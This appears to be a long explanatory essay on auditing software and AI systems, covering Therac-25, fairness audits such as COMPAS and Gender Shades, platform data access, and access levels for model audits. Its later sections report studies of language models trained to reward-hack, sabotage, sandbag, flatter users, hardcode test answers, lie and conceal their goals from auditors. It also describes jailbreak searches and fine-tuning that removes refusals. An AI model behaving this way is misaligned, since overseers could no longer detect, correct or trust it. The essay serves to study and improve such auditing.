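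All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. A test with no errors on last year's claims is weak evidence that a system will handle a new group of claimants correctly. It is also weak evidence of how the system will perform in use if it behaves differently when tested.

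### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a manager at the manufacturer, AECL, told users the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had been free of failures and typical of hospital work, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about one per 900 hours. AECL's safety analysis nevertheless put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, and gave no justification.

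The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. X-rays required about 100 times the beam current, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. By then the software was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and a programming error made it ignore changes for most of that time. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

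The screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. Two AECL engineers then spent a day testing the machine but could not reproduce the fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later a second patient received a fatal overdose.

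Leveson and Turner credit the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, with finding the cause. He retraced the operator's steps with her and discovered that the overdose occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it reliably. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years, and the operator had become faster with experience, so tests by slower typists did not resemble her use of it.

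A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment with the turntable out of position. A tester pressing it at random moments would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95% chance of triggering the fault, while somebody who had read the code could have triggered it deliberately.

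The coding errors were only part of the cause. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same editing error as the machine in Tyler, but its separate protective circuits stopped the beam and the error only blew fuses. AECL had left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one person wrote with very little documentation. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the malfunction. It modified the machine and claimed that the changes had made it at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima later cited this claim as one reason they had not suspected the machine when it burned an earlier patient there. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software error as it came to light did not make the machine safe.

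Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nobody should assign probabilities to software failures. In every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, somebody had used a probability estimate to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. Littlewood and Strigini had replied to similar objections from other engineers in 2011, arguing that uncertainty about software is real and that an honest calculation may sometimes show how little confidence the evidence supports. AECL's figures fit both views, because they gave false reassurance, but anyone who had compared them with 2,700 hours of use could have seen that they had no basis.

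Leveson's other main point, which is harder to answer with statistics, is that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than from code that fails to meet them. Testers who compare a program with its specification will pass a program that correctly implements a flawed specification.

### Choosing better tests

A Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. The problem then stopped for months. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so they unintentionally tested the machine better than its experienced operators did.

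Testers can look for such cases on purpose. If they know the program's structure, they can try values on either side of each threshold, run a counter past its maximum, or give a length that doesn't match the data. They can also measure which parts of the code their tests have run and write new tests for the rest. Symons and Horner caution that such coverage still leaves most routes through the code untried, because a single function often contains about ten branches.

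Testers can also search for failures adaptively, using each result to choose the next case. If a language model gets a chemistry question wrong, the tester asks more chemistry questions. This finds faults faster than random sampling, but the 3/n limit no longer applies, because the tester has chosen cases unlike those in ordinary use.

An auditor's choice of when to stop testing can also produce false findings. Suppose an auditor runs an ordinary significance test after every case and stops as soon as the results so far are statistically significant. An auditor who keeps going long enough is certain to find "evidence" of a fault in a system that has none.

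### Auditing as a series of bets

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) offer a way to search adaptively while controlling the risk of a false alarm. They define a failure mode as a sufficiently large group of cases (at least 5% of the total in their experiments) on which the system's average score falls below a chosen threshold. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that no failure mode exists and bets against it.

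Suppose the threshold is 80% accuracy. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a suspicious group and draws a case from it at random. A wrong answer from the system doubles the stake, and a right answer reduces it by a quarter. If the system is right exactly 80% of the time, the average stake after the bet is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing. If the system is more accurate, the auditor loses on average.

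When no failure mode exists, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20, or 5%. This holds however the auditor chooses the groups and whenever they stop. But if the auditor has found a group in which the system is right only half the time, the stake will typically pass 20 after about 15 cases. More elaborate versions of the method adjust the odds as the auditor learns, and spread the bets over different starting points in case the auditor takes a while to find the weak group.

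A pass is harder to certify than a failure. Zhou and colleagues consider a second hypothesis, that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a fixed number of cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the auditor has examined all of those cases, because the next one might lead to the weak group. Even then, a pass means only that this particular search found no failure mode. It is evidence that the system has none only if the search would eventually find any that existed.

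The first experiment used a set of difficult science questions to audit simulated systems that either had no failure mode or were worse at chemistry, especially at higher levels. Each audit was repeated 100 times. Adaptive searches detected the weakness much more often than sampling plans fixed in advance, and an auditor who already knew where it was could need as few as 15 to 25 cases. The fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. No method reported a failure mode in a system that had none.

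The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked its output on 81 notes in 28 categories. Its output matched theirs 88% of the time overall, above the audit's 83% threshold, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those where the system did badly. The best version of the method detected this poor performance more often than the fixed plans did, and with fewer notes.

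This method is useful for an overseer who can get only a few dozen expert judgements. However, both experiments used an automated auditor, so they don't show how well human auditors would search. The method would also miss a response that a model gives once in a million requests, because it looks for groups in which failure is fairly common.

### Forecasting rare failures

A company might test a language model on a few thousand requests and then receive billions from the public. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that larger scale from the small test. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a safe answer in testing may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. The researchers estimate this chance for each test request instead of only recording whether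 the model failed. They found that the highest chances in a sample follow a regular upward trend as the sample grows, and they extend that trend to predict the highest chance in a much larger set.

Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This improves on counting failures, which gives only the 3/n limit when there are none. But the method still assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the trend continues. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of assumption in 1993, since a statistical model that is accurate in the range people can test may be wrong beyond it. Extending a test of 1,000 requests a thousandfold also covers only a million requests, which a popular service may receive in less than a day.

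## What can an auditor find out from outside the system?

An auditor working without the company's co-operation usually has only black-box access to the system, and may see no more than an ordinary user does. The company can run the system as often as it likes, on any cases it chooses.

Observing a system's output is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. In the 1960s American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system that travel agents came to use for booking flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that agents and competitors noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American one that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The government opened antitrust investigations, and the airline's president told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 regulators required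 the owners of such systems to tell anyone who asked how the systems ranked flights.

The agents could spot the problem because it was blatant and they all saw much the same screen. Today's platforms show different things to different people, so one user's odd result proves little, and an auditor has to collect results systematically.

### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit a platform. One is the code audit, in which the auditor reads the source code. Companies rarely allow this, and publishing the code can help people who want to manipulate the system. The discussion site Reddit published most of its code but kept part secret to frustrate spammers. Even with the ranking code published, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did.

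A noninvasive user audit relies on volunteers, who answer questions about what a platform showed them or share their records. It captures what happens to real people, but their memories are unreliable. Surveys on other subjects have had error rates as high as 50% when researchers compared what people reported with what they had done. Software that records the screen avoids this problem, though volunteers may not want to share searches about their health or money. The auditor also can't control how volunteers use the platform, so if poorer volunteers get worse search results, the cause might be their income, where they live or what they searched for.

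In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many requests and saves the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count Netflix's film categories and found 76,897. Scraping is good for cataloging public information. It reveals less about how a platform treats different people, because the program's requests don't resemble any real user's.

A sock puppet audit is matched-pair testing in which software runs fake accounts that differ in only one characteristic, such as sex. Of the five designs, this one gives the best evidence that a characteristic changes the result. It can also cover subjects that volunteers might not discuss, such as HIV status. But the software may not behave as a real person would, and the results don't show how many real people the difference affects.

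A crowdsourced audit uses many paid or volunteer testers instead of software. They might run the same search from different countries and save the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this was the most promising design, partly because it carried less legal risk. It can be expensive, and testers differ in more ways than the one under study.

### An audit that companies acted on

Several companies sell software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products as an ordinary customer would use them, by submitting photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% for Microsoft to 12.1% for IBM, with the Chinese company Face++ in between. All three products had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women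 the rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, by which time all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did worse on the same photographs, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 22.5% at Kairos and 31.4% at Amazon.

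The audit probably contributed to the improvement, since Microsoft and IBM both referred to it when they released their updates. But nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't use their results to estimate how much the other three would have improved without the audit. Gains on posed portraits of politicians may not carry over to other pictures, or to other tasks such as checking whether two photographs show the same person.

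IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Both IBM's figure and the follow-up's 17.0% could be right, but a customer who accepted every answer would see an error rate closer to 17.0%.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, describes the news organisation's audit of it. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They searched criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years, and treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

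| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that COMPAS more often overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. Of the 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of those arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

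Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the right measure was predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who go on to reoffend. On ProPublica's own figures, this was 63% for black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854), so a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects their measures. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly rates a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group as higher risk. For each correct rating it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings by the share of the group who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

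FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The formula gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants.

When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can be equally accurate for both by some measures and still have different false positive rates. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 400 of the 1,000 in group B. In each group, the tool catches 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of its higher-risk ratings are correct. In group A, it correctly rates 300 people as higher risk and wrongly rates 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In group B, it correctly rates 240 people as higher risk and wrongly rates 160 of the 600 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 27%.

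Raising the false positive rate in group B to 40% would mean wrongly rating 240 people in that group as higher risk. If the tool still caught 240 reoffenders, half of its higher-risk ratings in group B would be correct. To keep the predictive value at 60%, it would have to catch 360 reoffenders in group B, or 90%, while still catching 60% in group A. The groups therefore have to differ in false positive rate, predictive value, or the share of reoffenders caught. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for a tool's average scores, with exceptions only when the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

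According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building ProPublica's dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more serious problem is that the records show arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates differ partly for that reason.

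The mathematics doesn't determine which measure to use. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who has to interpret a score may care more about predictive value. An auditor therefore needs to state a standard, preferably chosen before seeing the results, so that each side can't just pick the measure that suits it.

The same choice arises with DWP's advances model. For non-UK nationals, the model passes Northpointe's test because its flags were about as accurate for them as for UK nationals, but it fails ProPublica's because honest claimants among them were more than twice as likely to face a check. It fails both tests for claimants aged 55 to 65.

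### Choosing queries

Each query to a commercial language model costs money, and providers often limit how many a customer can send. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor) that needs fewer queries than ordinary sampling.

Suppose a system scores online comments for toxicity. To measure how well it works for one group, an auditor can pair toxic comments about that group with harmless ones and check how often the toxic comment gets the higher score. If the system ranks 90% of pairs correctly for one group and 76% for another, the gap is 14 percentage points. BAFA estimates this gap using a large pool of comments that people have already labelled by group and toxicity.

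1. Query the system on a few comments from each group and record its scores.
2. Train two small language models to imitate the system. Both must closely match every recorded score, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. Take the midpoint between the two gaps as the estimate. The distance between them indicates how uncertain it is.
4. Query the system on the comments about which the two imitations disagree most, then return to step 2.

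The researchers first tested BAFA on a toxicity model they had deliberately biased. BAFA's average error fell to 0.02 after 144 queries, whereas a conventional sample that represented each group in proportion needed 5,956. They then audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, for differences between men and women when it guessed people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries and the conventional sample 1,748. With a looser error target of 0.05, the gap was much smaller, at 148 queries against 212.

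The researchers knew the true gap, so they could tell when an estimate was close enough. A real auditor would have to rely on the range between the two imitations. This range contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the toxicity model, but only about a third of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the misses to the mismatch between the small imitations and the much larger model. The range missed by only about 0.01 on average, but the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045.

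BAFA also needs more computation in exchange for fewer queries, and one audit takes several hours on a powerful graphics processor. It measures only a gap that somebody has already thought to look for. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a company could audit itself on the measures where it does well and publish those results as reassurance.

### Causes

A precise measurement of a gap does not show what causes it. To check whether poor photographs explained their results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African images alone, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. The gap remained, but *Gender Shades* cautions that darker skin may not be the whole cause, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. The researchers couldn't check this because the companies had not described their training data.

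ProPublica acknowledged that none of the 137 questions used to produce COMPAS scores is about race. Its reporters tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. But they put everyone between 25 and 45 in a single age group. If the black defendants in that group were younger on average, and scores fall with age, some of the difference that ProPublica attributed to race was due to age.

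Sock puppet audits rule out many such explanations because the auditor decides how the accounts differ, but they leave others open. Suppose accounts presented as women see fewer advertisements for a well-paid job than otherwise identical accounts presented as men. The employer may have asked to reach men, or the platform's model may have learned that men click on such advertisements more often. Other advertisers may also be paying more to reach women and outbidding the employer. The auditor would see the same result in each case, but the remedy would be different.

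The difference might also be due to chance. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that what platforms show changes constantly and is often short-lived. An auditor can run several identical accounts at the same time to measure how much results vary even when the accounts are the same. Choosing between the remaining explanations often requires white-box access or the company's records.

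### Law and access to data

Scraping and fake accounts often break a platform's terms of service, and in the United States they once seemed to risk prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues feared that a website's owner could decide what counted as authorised. One of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service alone is not a crime under the Act. A platform can still block an auditor's accounts or sue. Results can also be hard to publish, because some scholarly associations have held that researchers must obey the terms.

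Auditors who rely on platforms for data can lose access to it. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that this has left a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' ability to provide it.

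The European Union has responded by giving researchers a legal way to get the data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the EU added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT to the services covered in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. The research must help detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

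Researchers who want data already public on a platform apply to the company. For non-public data, they must consider whether public data would be enough and then apply to a national regulator, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. Coimisiún na Meán handles requests for platforms established in Ireland. Researchers elsewhere can apply through their own country's regulator, which forwards the request. Applicants must show, among other things, that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

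Requesting platform data through regulators has proved slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team submitted through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two members of the team had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven requirements, including proof of the team's independence and data security.

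Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data to answer their own questions, but only from the largest platforms and search engines. It gives them no access to a benefits model like DWP's or to a bank's lending software. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 20 May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained data, although a European Commission official said the process was improving. The Act also requires yearly reports from outside auditors, which *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes as long and often hard to understand.

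## How much does access to a model's internals help?

Auditors working from outside a system often can't tell what causes a disparity, and they can easily miss a rare failure. Access to the model's internals ought to help with both, but companies are reluctant to grant it. Recent experiments have begun to measure how much it helps, which depends heavily on what the auditor wants to find out.

### Levels of access

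A company can grant an auditor several kinds of access separately. The first four rows of this table concern the model itself, and the last three concern how people built and use it.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Replies | Try chosen inputs and compare the outputs |
| Probabilities | See how close the model came to replying differently |
| Activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates for a particular input | Look for information that the reply leaves out |
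| Weights | Calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, or retrain the model to see what else it can do |
| Training data | Look for errors, bias and illegal material in what the model learned from |
| Documents | Find out what the developer tested and why it chose this design |
| Staff | Ask about gaps in the documents and get help running the model |

An auditor who sees only a model's replies has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for limited access to internals, such as probabilities or some activations, and "outside-the-box" for the kinds of access in the last three rows.

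Seeing only a model's output probabilities can help an auditor a lot. Suppose a language model refuses a dangerous request 100 times out of 100. By the 3/n rule, the chance of a dangerous answer could still be as high as 3%. An auditor who can see the probability of each word can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words, even if that chance is one in a million.

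Auditors also need time to use their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but some evaluators have had less than a week.

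### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can't test every input have to guess which ones matter, and that guessing has proved an unreliable way to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. A developer that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. And a black-box auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks harmful replies, the auditor learns little about what the model would do if someone got past the filter.

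An auditor who has a model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently. For an image classifier, the auditor can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, then change the pixels that matter most. This is harder with language models because words can't change by tiny amounts, but searches that use the weights still find inputs that look like gibberish and make the model misbehave, which a human tester would be unlikely to try. Researchers have also found effective attacks on closed commercial models by using an open model's weights to search for attacks and trying the results on the closed model. An auditor who can't get a company's weights may gain some of the benefit from a similar public model.

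Retraining can reveal abilities that don't normally show in a model's replies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few examples can undo this, which shows that the model never lost the ability to fulfill them. Such hidden abilities matter most if customers can retrain the model or if somebody might steal it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives direct evidence of how the particular system behaves, whatever is inside it. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, since an auditor with the weights can also run the model. But Casper and colleagues mostly list what deeper access makes possible, and they accept that methods for interpreting internals are imperfect. They do not show how much more an auditor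 would find.

### What developers fear

In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was drafting its AI Act, that auditing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim has some merit for training code, but a model's weights contain its decision rule.

Developers have stronger objections to giving evaluators this access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its size and design, which may be trade secrets. Someone who evaluates models for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another. If an evaluator's notes on how to get round a safeguard leaked, criminals could use them. Sharing training data can expose personal information. Supervising evaluators takes staff time and can delay a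 product's release.

Other industries have dealt with similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. For AI models, Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, or a remote interface through which auditors can analyse the weights without copying them. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one.

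These arrangements are not yet routine. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem, partly because an auditor could reconstruct the weights by combining some harmless-looking results. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also point out that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, who may spread more secrets than auditors would.

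### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared access with two other resources an auditor might ask for, data and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the target model each probe could use, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the probe's size, their measure of computing power. A neural network calculates in stages called layers, so they increased access by starting with the final answer and working back towards the input, one layer at a time. If two combinations of resources gave equally accurate results, an auditor could trade one for the other.

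In the first task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points for all but the smaller probes. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

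This makes sense because the gap is a difference in outputs, so an auditor can measure it from outputs alone. Suppose a lender approves about half of each group. An auditor who compares the approval rates of 50 people from each group will typically be wrong about the gap by 8 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls below 1 point, without any access to the weights. A larger probe probably helped partly because the experiment required it to learn from examples how to calculate the gap, whereas an auditor can simply subtract one average from the other.

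The second task was to detect when a developer gives an auditor manipulated answers. For example, an auditor might ask a lender's model about a 60-year-old applicant, and the lender might return the result for a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. The probe had to distinguish such answers from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored it by how often it ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

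Probes that received only the decision scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information about the applicant that later layers discard. For the other probes, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

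These scores depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the developer picked the most similar applicant with the opposite decision. The model was usually unsure about such applicants, so a probe that had the raw score detected the cheating almost every time. The researchers then matched the two applicants on the model's confidence, which made detection much harder. They did not simulate a developer who also fabricates the activations.

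### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. One model, told to deceive, replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply without the instruction, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not.

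The table gives average scores for the largest probes, on the same scale as before. All three columns include the text of the replies and a summary of the word probabilities.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
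| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For Gemma, access to one hidden layer helped about as much as 30 times the data. For Mistral the extra data helped more than the hidden layer, and for Qwen it helped far less. A law that set one level of access for every model would therefore give some auditors more than they need and others too little. Almost all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, although Mistral gained somewhat more from them. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

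Most of these gains disappeared when the researchers tested the same probes on other kinds of lie. With all the layers and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by picking an answer other than the one it normally gave. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than guessing. More training data tended to make the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which was absent here.

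The study has other serious limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. The researchers trained the probes on hundreds of models or thousands of transcripts for which they already knew the right answer, and a real auditor seldom has these. Unlike the query-efficient methods for outside audits, the probes could not choose their queries. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum. The study also did not test access to weights, training data or documents, which much of Casper and colleagues' case relies on.

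### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In a 2025 exercise led by researchers at Anthropic, four teams investigated a language model without knowing what was wrong with it. The researchers had trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

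This result suggests that deeper access helps, but it comes from one model, and only one team lacked that access. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. An auditor who can search the training data might discover what a model learned without interpreting any activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much larger scale. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent that talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the model being audited.

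White-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. None of the tools let the agent search the training data, so these results don't contradict the 2025 exercise.

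One of the white-box tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often label. It helped the agent detect a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, although two black-box tools reached 15. Another model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The tool highlighted features related to the inputs and outputs of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

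### Do the results carry over?

Auditors do well when a model does little to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and raised no false alarm about two harmless models. An earlier AI agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models it was auditing.

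An auditor can find some planted flaws through queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor found, in 96% of runs, the flaws that researchers had planted in medical prediction models. But when the researchers checked the other problems it reported, many did not exist.

Even with internal access, auditors have done badly on harder cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five correctly, and two of five when they could also retrain the models. Theorists have also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are undetectable by any feasible examination, even with access to the weights.

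The way researchers build their test models also affects the results. Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained language models to follow a known decision rule, such as when to buy a car, so they could check whether white-box tools help an auditor recover the rule. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this training had damaged the models' general conversation and made their written reasoning look unnatural. They retrained 80 of the models more gently. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates activations partway through a model into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

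Tests on damaged models may therefore underrate some tools. But Wang and colleagues also note that narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may therefore not find faults that arise in ordinary training, which may be spread more widely through the model.

### Interpretability as evidence

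Casper and colleagues hope that interpretability could provide evidence that a fault is absent, which testing rarely can. Their example is a model that might tailor its answers to whether the user has said they are liberal or conservative. If no classifier could detect this from the model's activations, the model could hardly be responding to it. This reasoning is sound, but a classifier may fail because it isn't good enough. A capable model's activations will also usually encode what the user has said, and finding that information there shows that the model could use it but doesn't establish that it does.

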